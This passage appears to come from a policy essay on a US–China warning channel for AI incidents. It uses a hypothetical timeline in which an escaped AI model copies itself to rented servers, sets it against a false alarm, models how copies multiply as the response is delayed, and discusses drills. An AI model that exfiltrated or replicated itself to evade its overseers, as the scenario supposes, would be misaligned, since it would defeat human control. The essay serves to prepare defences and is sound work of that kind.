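Suppose a monitor at an American AI company flags a very large file being sent to a rented server in Hangzhou. After an hour the engineers still can't explain it, so the American duty officer sends a notice. Her Chinese counterpart acknowledges it half an hour later and asks the data centre to preserve its logs.

Three hours after the alarm, the data centre reports that the server's AI chips are working at full capacity under an account that the company doesn't recognise. Two separately collected records now fit an escaped copy. At 3:20 two American officers raise the warning to a concern. The data centre pauses the account and starts searching.

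Up to this point, a real escape and a false alarm look identical. The search separates them:

| Time since the alarm | Real emergency | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 5:00 | The file matches the model's digital fingerprint, and the logs show a second copy leaving for Singapore | The file contains video, and a contractor produces the company's order to process it |
| 5:30 | Washington sends an emergency message to Beijing and Singapore | Washington withdraws the warning |
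| 6:00 | Both governments have had the affected servers cut off | The data centre has restored the account |

In the false alarm, both records were accurate, but the contractor's job was the innocent cause of both the transfer and the busy chips. The contractor's order and the contents of the file settled the matter. The lack of a fingerprint match would not have been enough on its own.

In the real emergency, investigators still have to look for other copies after 6:00, so Washington renews the emergency twice before lowering it to a concern late on the second day. The servers stay offline until someone has checked them, even after the level drops.

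To see how delay affects the spread, assume that the number of copies doubles every four hours until the servers go offline. A real system might spread much faster, or not at all.

| Delay in the real emergency | Servers cut off | Copies by then |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6:00 | 2 |
| A minister takes three extra hours to approve the emergency message | 9:00 | 4 |
| The company investigates for an extra day before the notice | 30:00 | 128 |

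The contractor in the false alarm loses a little over two hours of work. If Washington took another day to send the correction, the contractor would lose more than 26 hours, and Chinese investigators would spend the day looking for something that didn't exist.

A single alarm would have worked less well in either case. If it had automatically disconnected the data centre at 3:20, every customer there would have lost service for more than two and a half hours because of a video job. If it had required proof of an escape, Washington would have sent nothing at 3:20, and nobody would have carried out the search that produced the proof.

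### What drills and test messages can reveal

The Future Society (2026), in its report on a 2025 roundtable in Athens about serious AI incidents, concluded that response capacity "exists on paper only". The easiest way to check whether this is true of a warning line is to send a test message. The test shows whether anyone answers at night on a public holiday, how long translation takes and whether the duty officer knows whom to call next.

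The test should continue past the office that first receives it, because Norway's notice of a rocket launch in 1995 got no further than Russia's foreign ministry. The sender could include a code word that the receiver has to pass to a data centre's night manager, who replies with a second one. If the second word never arrives, the two governments know that a real warning might not have reached the data centre either.

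Exercises with invented incidents can test officials' judgement. The Institute for Security and Technology ran two and found a gap in what people knew about the consequences of losing control of an AI system. In an exercise, officials from both countries could receive the same evidence in instalments and choose an alert level each time, without knowing whether the scenario was an escape or a false alarm. The organisers could then count how often the two sides chose the same level and measure how long they took to withdraw the false alarms. The dialogue Godek and Elmgren propose would develop shared definitions and review real incidents afterwards, and it could review exercises too.

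Drills can't show whether a government will answer during a political crisis or believe a rival's bad news. Drills can also cause false alarms. Oliveira recommended removing "this is not a drill" from Hawaii's practice script, and the FCC advised separating test systems from live ones.

Successful drills can be misleading if they leave out the hardest part, ending the alert. In December 2017, Hawaii's agency held three unannounced missile exercises, but its formal review of them didn't mention the need for better instructions on ending an alert. An exercise for the AI channel should run until the data centre's night manager has received the correction and restored the customer's account.
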